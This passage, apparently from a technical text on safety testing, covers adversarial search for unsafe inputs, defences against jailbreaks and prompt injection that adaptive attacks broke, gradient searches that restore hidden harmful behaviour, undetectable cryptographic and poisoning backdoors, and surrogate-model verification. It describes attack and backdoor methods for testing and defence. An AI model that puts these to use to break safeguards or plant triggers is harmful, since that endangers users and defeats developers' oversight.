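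*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares this algorithm with sampling on rare events. When the probability was below one divided by the number of samples, the algorithm gave the most accurate estimates, ahead of fitting a bell curve to sampled values. Plain sampling did worse than always guessing zero. For example, with 10,000 samples and a true probability of one in a million, sampling usually gives zero, but about one time in 100 it finds the event and reports one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The networks were simple and had random, untrained weights, so they contained no learned triggers for the algorithm to find.

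## Adversarial optimisation and what a failed search shows

Sampling, splitting and forecasting all estimate how often failures happen. A tester who only wants to know whether an unsafe input exists can search for one directly, as attackers do, using each result to choose the next input. When the input is a list of numbers, the usual method is gradient ascent on the severity score.

### Climbing the severity score

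The *gradient* at an input lists how fast the severity score changes as each number in the input increases. Together these rates give the direction in which the score rises fastest. The search works like this:

1. Start at a random input, or at a given one, such as a photo that the model labels correctly.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Take a step of a chosen length in that direction.
4. If the step leads outside the allowed set of inputs, move to the nearest point inside it. This is called projection.
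5. Repeat from step 2 until the score reaches zero or the step budget runs out.
6. Start again somewhere else, and keep the highest score from all the runs.

Researchers usually call this *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The name says "descent" because they minimise a safety margin, which is the same as maximising severity. For images, the allowed set is often a small box around the original, in which each pixel can change by at most 8 levels out of 255. Uesato and colleagues start at a random point in the box, in case a search that follows the gradient from the original image would get stuck.

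In the ten-dimensional cube, the severity score is 0.1 minus the distance to the ball's centre, so the gradient always points at the centre. No point of the cube is more than 2.85 from that centre, and the search only has to come within 0.1 of it, so a gradient search that moves 0.05 at a time needs at most 55 steps. If the ball is in the middle of the cube, a typical start needs about 17. Random search needs about 3.9 billion draws on average.

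A tester who can't see inside the model can estimate the gradient by nudging one input number at a time. In ten dimensions that takes 11 runs per step, or about 600 runs for the longest route. An image has thousands of numbers, so Uesato and colleagues nudge all of them at once in a random direction, compare the score with the one from the opposite nudge, and average over many such pairs.

All of this depends on the score. If the judge returns only pass or fail, the score is −1 everywhere outside the ball, so the gradient there is zero and the search never moves from its starting point. Restarting it then amounts to random search.

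A score can also mislead the search. Suppose 90% of starting points lead to a second peak, where the score is a safe −0.05, and the rest lead to the ball. The tester then needs 29 restarts for a 95% chance that at least one run reaches the ball. If only one starting point in a million leads to the ball, the tester needs three million restarts for the same chance. The rule of three still applies, but it bounds the share of starting points from which this search succeeds, not the failure rate.

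### Why unsafe inputs are often close to safe ones

Adversarial searches often find changes to an image that are too small to notice but make a classifier fail, even when the classifier labels nearly every ordinary image correctly. Much of the reason is geometric.

Suppose each input is a list of *n* numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If the unsafe region has probability *μ*, and *μ* is below one half, then at least half of all draws lie within a distance of

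−*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

from it. Here Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *μ* of the probability below it. This is the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. For a failure rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is −4.75, so half of all draws are within 4.75 standard deviations of an unsafe input. A typical draw in 1,000 dimensions has a length of √1,000, or about 31.6, standard deviations. Changing a typical input by 15% of its length is therefore enough. A change of 22% is enough for 99% of draws.

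Suppose the unsafe region consists of all inputs whose first number is above 4.75*σ*, so that its edge is flat. About one in a million draws lands there. The first number of a typical draw is near zero, so raising it by about 4.75*σ* makes the input unsafe. No other shape with the same probability can keep half of the draws farther away.

| Failure rate | Distance that reaches half of all draws | As a share of typical length, 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions | 100,000 dimensions |
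|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33*σ* | 74% | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75*σ* | 150% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03*σ* | 222% | 22% | 2.2% |

In ten dimensions the inequality is almost uninformative, but in 100,000 it implies that most safe inputs are very close to an unsafe one. Reducing the failure rate from one in a million to one in a trillion moves the unsafe inputs only about 50% farther away. Conversely, a proof that more than half of draws have no unsafe input within 4.75*σ* would show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A search that finds no unsafe input within that distance doesn't prove that none exists there.

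Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this inequality to connect classifiers' mistakes on images with random noise to *adversarial examples*, which are made by tiny deliberate changes. Researchers had mostly studied the two problems separately. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image made up of 3,072 numbers, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest mislabelled image is only 0.23 away.

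Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues used gradient search on five of them to find the mistakes nearest to noisy images. The distances were already close to the maximum that the inequality allows. Training on adversarial examples moved the mistakes farther away, mostly by reducing the number of mistakes in noise. The exception was one classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small deliberate changes without getting better at handling noise.

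Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a network that had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, so the right answer was always known. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, which gives an upper confidence bound of 1.5 in 10 million on its error rate. The researchers then ran a gradient search that could only move along the sphere, so the right answer never changed. The search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

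They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary they could write as a formula with 500 coefficients. It too made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But 325 of the coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, so mistakes certainly existed. The researchers estimated the failure rate at about 10^−20. Even at that rate, their theorem implies that the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.4.

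These results assume a simple input distribution. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends them to any "concentrated" space, meaning one where nearly every point is close to any region of substantial probability. In such a space, no classifier with a fixed error rate such as 1% can resist small deliberate changes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a related theorem, in which the chance that an input has a nearby adversarial example approaches 100% as dimensions are added, provided the distribution isn't too sharply peaked. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cautions that it is unclear whether real images are concentrated enough for such theorems to apply. The theory fits typed prompts even less well, because they are strings of tokens and don't follow a bell curve.

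### One failure found, or none

One real, reproducible failure is enough to show that some input makes the model behave unsafely. Checking failures matters more in adversarial search than in random sampling, because the search moves towards whatever the judge flags, including outputs it flags by mistake.

A failed search shows much less. If the highest severity score it reached was −0.02, the worst input scores at least −0.02, but it could score far higher. Uesato and colleagues define a model's *adversarial risk* as its average loss when each test input is replaced by the worst input in its neighbourhood. The average loss under a particular attack is a lower bound on this risk, and they call the gap between the two the model's *obscurity* to that attack. A model can do well on a test because it has few unsafe inputs or because the attack is bad at finding them, and you can't tell which from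 the score alone.

When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the sphere experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no mistakes. They note that this does not mean there were none.

A search's hit rate also doesn't measure the failure rate. In the ten-dimensional cube, gradient search succeeds from every starting point when the score is smooth and from almost none when the judge returns only pass or fail, but the failure rate is 2.6 in 10 billion in both cases.

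In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several published search programs on one image classifier, with pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255. The classifier mislabelled 11.2% of the unchanged images.

| Search program | Steps | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 100 | 27.0% |
| MIFPE | 100 | 34.9% |
| PGD | 100 | 37.3% |
| AutoAttack, a standard benchmark | 4,900 | 41.4% |
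| DAWA | 100 | 68.0% |
| DAWA, longer version | 1,000 | 70.5% |

This classifier's defence gives every label a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to put altered images of cats under "dummy cat", which it then reports as "cat". The older programs try to raise any other label above "cat". The easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", so they often raise that, and the classifier still gives the right answer. DAWA's score rises only when a wrong label overtakes both "cat" and "dummy cat". With that score, 100 steps found far more mistakes than AutoAttack's 4,900. The 70.5% is again a lower bound, since a better search might find more mistakes.

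The same problem affects chatbot tests that report an *attack success rate*. For the same model, a lab that tries each request once will report a lower rate than a lab that counts a request as broken if any of 100 tries works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on such mismatched comparisons.

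### Defences that later searches broke

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues retested five published defences for image classifiers, using a stronger search for attacks than the original papers had. One defence for small photos fell from 75% accuracy under attack to below 10%. Three defences for larger photos fell from 75% to 0%, from 36% to below 1%, and from 15% to 0%. Only adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images, stayed near its original 47%.

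Some of these defences had made the gradient useless for finding the model's mistakes without removing them, which is called gradient masking. Others had been tested only with attacks designed for an undefended model. Uesato and colleagues advise asking whether the test would detect unsafe inputs if the model had any, because that question is easier to reason about than whether any exist.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists similar cases. Researchers defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial images, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, then thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. Each time, they used *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for the specific defence.

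Language models have had the same problem recently. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search programs, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that add wording to the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked every success by hand to rule out scoring errors.

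In a public contest with more than 500 participants, people broke the defences in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had failed.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken but not how much computing power this takes. A developer who is mainly worried about casual misuse might still want a defence that only a large amount of computing power can break. That developer would need success rates at several compute budgets, since a single rate from a search with no tight limit would not help much.

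Like splitting, gradient search is less reliable on text because changing a single word can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found that people and search programs that propose and score whole prompts were more dependable. One widely used gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens. A failed gradient search over prompts is therefore particularly weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

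Similar reversals occur with AI agents that look at web pages. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, describe an earlier test in which altered images misled an agent 93.3% of the time. Compressing the images as JPEG files before the agent saw them cut this to 21.6%, but attacks designed to survive compression raised the rate to 53.3%. In their own tests of heavy JPEG compression, the model kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks designed for lighter compression. Adding one attack that covered the heavier setting reduced accuracy to 58.5%.

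Lin and colleagues also use two checks that could help any tester whose search has failed. They extend the search from 60 steps to 180 to see whether the result has settled. They also allow larger changes and confirm that accuracy doesn't rise. The larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller one, so the true worst-case accuracy can't rise, and any measured rise must come from a flaw in the search.

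Ford and colleagues suggest another check that takes little compute: adding random noise to the images. Several image defences that adaptive attacks had broken handled noise no better than an undefended model, so their developers could have seen signs of the weakness through random sampling alone.

### One search, three models

A search that works on one model can fail on another that has the same problem. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three models, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, on data that mixed useful traits with harmful ones, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. Every training example with a harmful trait carried a new token that users can't type. The models learned to associate the harmful behaviour with that token, which the researchers removed before deployment.

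On sports and finance questions, none of 21 typed prompts raised the danger of the models' answers more than 0.02 above the original model's level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Holmes then used the models' weights to run a gradient search for system prompts to restore the behaviour. As a benchmark, they used models trained with an ordinary English label instead of the new token, where typing the label restores the behaviour. On Gemma, the search restored the behaviour almost as much as in the benchmark. It restored about half as much on OLMo and did not work on Qwen.

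Africa and Holmes conclude from several other tests that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The failed search on Qwen therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. The search may have failed because no typed prompt can reach the behaviour, or because it missed one that can. It is sensible to try a search first on a model known to have the behaviour, but success on Gemma would not have shown that the search worked on Qwen.

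A user might also struggle to use the prompts that did work. They were highly irregular, asked directly for bad advice, or both, and Africa and Holmes expect that an ordinary input filter could catch them.

### Unsafe points that no one can type

The input space a tester searches also matters, because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware could still supply the removed token's embedding, but a chat user can't.

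A gradient search over embeddings is much easier than one over text, because embeddings are continuous. But it usually ends at embeddings that don't match any real tokens. To get a prompt, the tester has to replace each embedding with the nearest real token, and the resulting prompt may no longer cause the unsafe behaviour.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) show how wide this gap can be in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, though they were trying to make answers safer. In five models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, they adjusted the embeddings of harmful prompts to lower the harm rating of the model's answer. This removed nearly all the harmful answers, typically in two steps. Yet when they converted the adjusted embeddings back to the nearest tokens, they got the original prompt every time. The same text could therefore produce a harmful answer or a safe one, depending on embedding changes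 that no user could make by typing.

This result is less surprising because their method keeps each prompt's embeddings close to the originals. They also did not test how easily the same technique makes a safe model unsafe. But an unsafe point that a tester finds by searching embeddings could likewise become a harmless sentence when converted back to text.

If users can only enter text, finding an unsafe embedding doesn't show that an unsafe prompt exists. The tester still has to find text that triggers the behaviour. But a proof that a region of the embedding space contains no unsafe points also covers every prompt whose embeddings lie in that region.

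### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Better searches can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger that testers have no practical way of finding.

Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature. If so, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The trainer can use the key to turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

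Suppose a model behaves unsafely only when its input contains a valid digital signature, and forging one takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about 11 trillion years. Failures are much easier to find in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that fails on one input in a trillion, because a tester would need only about a trillion random guesses on average.

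This guarantee applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two other constructions, for simple kinds of network, in which the trainer changes only the random numbers used in training. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a network from one trained honestly.

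But a tester can sometimes find failures even when the trigger is hidden. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of these constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the trigger's. The tester would not know the network had been tampered with, but could still show that it was unsafe.

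Bogdanov and colleagues built a hidden trigger for deeper networks that is hard to exploit without a secret vector. The networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input. The trainer chooses those numbers so that adding the secret vector to any input barely changes the output. A face-recognition system with this flaw might treat two very different images as the same person. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the secret can find a pair of inputs that the network confuses to a similar degree.

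The altered networks are statistically almost indistinguishable from honest ones, so honest networks of this type must contain such pairs too. These honest networks therefore have unsafe inputs that no practical search can find, even though nobody has tampered with them. The result covers only networks that have this first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. Most commercial models aren't built this way.

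Many attackers can only add examples to the training data, labelled according to a secret rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that these attackers can't plant every kind of trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, an easy secret rule worked for the attacker, and the defender could recover it. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

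This doesn't protect against a trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, because such a trainer doesn't need to teach the model by example. The defender in Kaneko's proof also needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and a tester whose searches have all failed doesn't have any.

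## The probability that any unsafe input exists

Failing to find an unsafe input doesn't prove that none exists. For many networks, if an attacker can feed in any numbers at all, every output can be produced by some input, including every unsafe output. This can be proved without any testing. When the inputs are limited, the answer is less clear, but a tester can estimate the probability that an unsafe input exists from how close the tested inputs came to failing.

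### Networks that can produce any output

A function is *surjective* if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that many standard parts of neural networks are surjective. Their main theorem covers any layer that normalises its input (rescales it to a standard size), computes something from the result, and adds this to the original input. Most modern language models use this design, called Pre-LayerNorm.

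A simplified layer with one input number, *x*, shows why the theorem holds. Normalising limits the size of the numbers the layer computes with, which limits what it adds to *x*. Suppose it always adds between −5 and 5, and an attacker wants an output of 100. The output is at most 100 when *x* is 95 and at least 100 when *x* is 105. Because the output changes continuously, it must equal 100 for some *x* from 95 to 105. Real layers take long lists of numbers, and for those Jiang and Haghtalab replace this argument with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

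The argument holds for any continuous calculation inside the layer, so it holds for any weights. If each layer in a stack can produce any output, so can the whole stack. Safety training changes the weights but not the design, so it can't remove this property.

Some other designs don't have it:

| Part of a network | Can it produce any output? |
|---|---|
| Attention (which combines information from different tokens) or a multilayer perceptron, with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes, with any weights |
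| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Nearly any output, with almost any weights |
| Attention alone | Not always: a whole range of weights rules out some outputs |
| Two-layer perceptron alone, with common activation functions | Not always, for the same reason |

The theorem also applies to some image generators and robots. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in small steps. If the steps add no randomness, every image has some starting noise that leads to it. For a common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that leads to it. But the theorem allows the observations to be any numbers, including ones that no real sensor would return.

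Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk more severe for robots than for chatbots, because an attacker may know exactly which flight path would make a drone hit something. Someone who wants secret instructions from a chatbot doesn't know the text in advance, and making the model repeat known text reveals nothing new. But attackers sometimes force a model to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", and the model may then continue with information they didn't have.

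To test the theory, Jiang and Haghtalab chose 45 target texts for GPT-2, an early language model. Twenty were sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 were strings of random words. A gradient search over embeddings found an input for each of the 45 texts, taking about ten seconds per token.

In this test, the researchers chose a separate embedding for each position in the output. A chatbot in normal use reads its own earlier output at those positions, so an attacker controls only the prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a simplified version of this process is never surjective. Whatever the prompt, the vector the network computes at the second step must stay within a fixed distance of the vector from the first step. This doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because the outputs they can't reach may all be harmless.

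Typed prompts are even more limited, because they correspond to isolated points in the embedding space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concerns injectivity, which is a separate property. An injective function never gives the same output for two different inputs, but it can still leave many outputs unreachable.

### Limiting the inputs

If every network of a given design has an unsafe input, knowing that one exists doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. Asking whether an unsafe input exists is informative only when the set of inputs is limited. In the example above, if *x* has to lie between −10 and 10, the output can't exceed 15, so it can't reach 100.

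The right limit on inputs depends on the system. For an image classifier it might be all images within a small distance of a given photo, for a chatbot all text up to a certain length, and for an aircraft all physically possible speeds and positions. A proof can sometimes settle whether such a set contains an unsafe input. Otherwise, the tester can only form a credence that it does.

### Scores between the tests

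Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and eleven evenly spaced tests all have a severity score of −1. To work out how likely the score is to reach zero between tests, the tester has to assume something about how fast the score can change. A *prior* over severity functions describes which curves are plausible before any testing. The tester keeps only the curves that pass through the measured scores and calculates the probability that such a curve reaches zero.

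The simplest prior is Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate stretches are independent. Over a distance *h*, the score changes by a random amount with variance *vh*, where *v* is the *variance rate*. If *v* is 4, the typical change between two tests 0.1 apart is √0.4, or about 0.63.

Suppose two neighbouring tests are safe by margins *a* and *b*, so their scores are −*a* and −*b*. The chance that the score reaches zero between them is

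exp(−2*ab*/(*vh*)).

If a path starts at −*a*, touches zero and ends at −*b*, flipping the part after the first touch upside down gives a path that ends at +*b*. The two paths are equally likely because Brownian motion is equally likely to go up or down. Every path from −*a* to +*b* crosses zero, so the paths that touch zero and end at −*b* are together as likely as all the paths that end at +*b*. The chance that a path ending at −*b* touched zero is therefore the likelihood of ending at +*b* divided by the likelihood of ending at −*b*. For a bell curve with variance *vh*, this is exp(−(*a*+*b*)²/(2*vh*)) divided by exp(−(*a*−*b*)²/(2*vh*)), which simplifies to the formula above.

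In the example, each gap has a chance of exp(−5), or 0.67%, of containing an unsafe input. The ten gaps are independent once the scores at the tests are known, so the chance that an unsafe input exists is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)^10, or 6.5%.

| Tests | *v* | Chance in each gap | Chance that an unsafe input exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, all scoring −1 | 4 | 0.67% | 6.5% |
| 21, all scoring −1 | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.09% |
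| 11, all scoring −1 | 10 | 13.5% | 77% |
| 11, one in the middle scoring −0.2 and the rest −1 | 4 | 37% in the two gaps beside it | 62% |

Roughly doubling the number of tests cuts the probability that any unsafe input exists by a factor of about 70. One test that comes close to failing raises it to 62% and also shows where to test next.

The variance rate *v* matters just as much, and the tester rarely knows it well. Suppose an estimate from ten score changes, measured on an earlier version of the model, is 4. With so few changes, the 95% upper confidence bound on *v* is about 10. The data are therefore compatible with a 6.5% chance that an unsafe input exists (*v* = 4) and with a 77% chance (*v* = 10). Estimating *v* from the current scores could be worse. All eleven are identical here, so the estimate would be zero, and the tester would report no chance of an unsafe input.

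The chance also rises with the size of the input space. If the space were 100 times as long, with tests at the same spacing and all scoring −1, the chance with *v* = 4 would be 99.9%. As the space grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, which agrees with the result for unrestricted inputs.

### Gaussian-process surrogates

Most systems have more than one input number, so testers use a more general prior called a *Gaussian process*. It assumes that the scores at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve, and that scores are more strongly correlated when their inputs are closer together. In a common version, the scores at two inputs that differ by *d* in one number have a correlation of exp(−*θd*²), where *θ* controls how quickly the score can vary. If *θ* is 25, scores at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and scores at inputs 0.4 apart have almost none.

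Fitting the process to the measured scores produces a surrogate model, which gives a predicted score and a standard deviation for every untested input. If the predicted score at some input is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, that input has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

The chance that at least one input is unsafe is harder to calculate because the scores are correlated. If 1,000 untested inputs each have a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 63% when their scores are independent but only 0.1% when they always rise and fall together. One way to estimate this chance is to draw many random functions from the fitted process and calculate the fraction that reach zero anywhere.

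Surrogates can also guide a search for unsafe inputs. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a Gaussian process to calculate each candidate input's chance of breaking a safety rule. They pick the next test at random, favouring candidates with a higher chance, then refit the Gaussian process and repeat.

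They tested this on a simulated car with automatic transmission, where the inputs were the throttle and brake settings over time. One rule was that the car must not exceed 75 km/h within 10 seconds if the engine stays below 4,000 revolutions per minute. Their method needed 8.5 simulations on average to find inputs that broke this rule, compared with 43 for the best of three methods in S-TaLiRo, an established tool.

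The tester also has to choose how to describe inputs that change over time with a limited list of numbers. In an example from Silvetti and colleagues, a one-second signal is unsafe only if it stays low until 0.51 seconds and is high from 0.55 seconds on. If the tester divides the second into ten equal steps, the signal can change at 0.5 and 0.6 seconds but not in between. Even a perfect search of these signals would find nothing unsafe, and the tester could wrongly conclude that no unsafe signal exists. Silvetti and colleagues therefore let the search choose when the signal changes. They start with constant signals and add changes gradually, because each change adds two numbers to the search and requires more simulations.

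### Part-X: dividing the space into safe and unsafe regions

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, wanted to give engineers something to report when a search finds no failure. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Treat the whole input space as one region, run some tests and fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
2. Run more tests where the surrogate expects the worst scores.
3. Use the surrogate to estimate the highest and lowest plausible scores in the region. Label it safe if even the highest is below zero, and unsafe if even the lowest is above zero.
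4. Cut each undecided region in half and repeat the process on both halves, with a separate surrogate for each.
5. Keep running some tests in the labelled regions, and withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.
6. Stop when the test budget runs out, or when every region has a label or is too small to cut.

Separate surrogates can model a score that varies quickly in one part of the space and slowly in another, or that jumps between them. Pedrielli and colleagues describe two outputs: the probability that an unsafe input exists, and the share of the input space that is unsafe. But their results give only the unsafe share, which they interpret as the probability that an unsafe input exists.

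The probability that any unsafe input exists is not the same as the share of inputs that are unsafe, which equals the failure rate when inputs are drawn uniformly from the space. The main Part-X experiment shows how much the two can differ. It used a simulated F-16 fighter jet with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The three inputs were the aircraft's starting roll, pitch and yaw angles, and a run failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. For each starting height, the researchers ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations each time, and compared it with random sampling.

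| Starting height (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random-sampling runs that found a crash | Unsafe share estimated by Part-X | Lowest altitude in any Part-X simulation (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 in a million | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 in a million | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 in a million | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 in a million | 0.06 |
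| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 in a billion | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 61.7 |

From 2,300 feet, the unsafe share is only 0.07%, but an unsafe input certainly exists because every run found one. The lowest altitude rises by about one foot for each extra foot of starting height, so crashes probably become impossible somewhere between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet. Across that tenth of a foot, the estimated unsafe share falls only from 3.3 to 3.1 in a million, but the answer to whether an unsafe input exists changes from yes to probably no.

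Part-X was clearly better than random sampling at finding rare crashes, but its advantage was smaller when neither method found any. For simulations starting from 2,338.5 feet, Part-X's 95% interval for the unsafe share across the 50 runs went up to 8.8 in a million. The random-sampling runs included 250,000 simulations without a crash, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12 in a million. That bound is only slightly higher, and it needs no assumption about how smoothly the score varies.

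A small spread between runs can also be misleading. Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on three mathematical functions of two inputs. For two of them, the estimated size of the unsafe region was within about 1% of a separate estimate from 150,000 random samples. For the third, it was about 4% too high, though the standard error they report for the 50 runs was thousands of times smaller than this gap. The runs shared assumptions, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

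Pedrielli and colleagues also prove bounds on how much of the space the algorithm labels wrongly. The proofs assume that the tester knows how quickly the score varies and that each surrogate predicts held-out scores well. Even if both assumptions hold, a wrongly labelled region of negligible size can still contain an unsafe input.

### Replacing the smoothness assumption with a check

*Conformal inference* avoids assumptions about smoothness by measuring how wrong the surrogate's predictions are. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) draw 100 inputs from a stated distribution over a region, simulate them all, and fit a surrogate to half of the scores. They use the surrogate to predict the other 50 scores and sort the errors by size. For a 95% guarantee, they take the 49th smallest error. The score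 of a new input from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of being within that error of its prediction.

Suppose the 49th smallest error is 0.3 and the surrogate's highest predicted score in the region is −0.5. A new input then has at least a 95% chance of scoring −0.2 or lower, so the region gets a "safe" label. If the highest prediction were −0.2, the region would remain undecided, and Fan and colleagues would split it and test the parts.

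This guarantee holds however badly the surrogate fits, because a bad fit produces larger errors and so a wider margin. But it only bounds the failure rate, and up to 5% of the inputs in a "safe" region can be unsafe, so it doesn't show whether any unsafe input exists. If 100 random simulations in a region all passed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The surrogate's main advantage is that it also predicts how close each input comes to failing.

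Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars, aircraft and an artificial pancreas, using two to ten input numbers. In the largest test, the inputs were the times and sizes of a diabetic patient's five daily meals, and blood sugar had to stay below a limit. The method labelled the whole input space safe with 95% confidence, but the researchers' comparison data showed that 6.6% of it was unsafe.

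One possible reason is that the pancreas tests used only ten simulations per region. If half of them were used to fit the surrogate, only five errors were left for the check. The largest of five errors supports a guarantee of only 83%, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 errors.

Splitting could also have contributed, because each time the algorithm splits a region, the parts get another chance to receive a safe label. The 95% guarantee is an average over all attempts, including those that end without a label, so it may not hold for the regions that do receive one. The same problem arises when a developer repeats a test until it shows no failures.

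### When the probability can be wrong

Any of these surrogates can miss a narrow spike in the severity score. Suppose the score is −1 everywhere except in an interval of width 0.001 between two of the eleven tests, where it rises to +1 and falls again. Under the Brownian prior with *v* = 4, that rise is a change of about 45 standard deviations, so the prior gives the spike almost no chance of existing. Random search assumes nothing about the shape of the score, and 3,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting the spike. Neither method would find a hidden trigger protected by a digital signature.

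The method needs many more tests when the input consists of more numbers. Tests spaced 0.1 apart along every axis require 11 tests for one input number, 121 for two and about 26 billion for ten. A smoother prior or a well-guided search needs fewer tests, but only by assuming more about the untested inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X with at most three input numbers and list higher dimensions as future work.

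A tester can check a surrogate by fitting it without some of the tests and seeing whether it predicts their scores. This shows whether its typical errors are about the size expected. It doesn't reveal spikes, because the left-out tests will usually have missed them too.

A stronger check would compare the estimated probabilities with known answers. If a method gives 200 systems a 10% chance each of having an unsafe input, about 20 should have one. The network for predicting car collisions that Webb and colleagues used would suit this check. Formal verification has already shown which properties it can violate, so a tester could see whether a surrogate's probabilities match. Pedrielli and colleagues did include cases with known answers: the F-16 could crash from 2,300 feet but not from 2,400. But both heights are far from the point where crashes become impossible, so these were easy cases.

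Silvetti, Fan, Pedrielli and their colleagues all tested simulated machines and medical devices, not language models. A language model does have a usable severity score. If a prompt counts as unsafe when its elicitation probability is above one in 1,000, the score can be the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of the threshold. With base-10 logarithms, a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million has a score of −3.

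As with splitting, the harder part is deciding which prompts are close to each other. Eshra and colleagues' method of turning 200 numbers into a prompt would give every prompt a position in a continuous space. But trying just two values for each number would take about 10^60 tests. Almost every prompt would therefore be far from any tested one, so the surrogate's estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior.

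## Proving that a region contains no unsafe input

A surrogate model can miss a narrow spike in the severity score because it only estimates the score between tested inputs. To rule spikes out, a tester needs a fact about the model being tested that holds at every input, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. Formal verification instead calculates limits on the model's outputs over a whole region without running any tests.

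### Clearing a region with a limited number of tests

The *Lipschitz constant* of the severity score, *L*, is the most the score can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If a tested input scores −*m*, the score can't reach zero at any input closer than *m*/*L*. One test therefore rules out unsafe inputs in the ball of radius *m*/*L* around the tested input.

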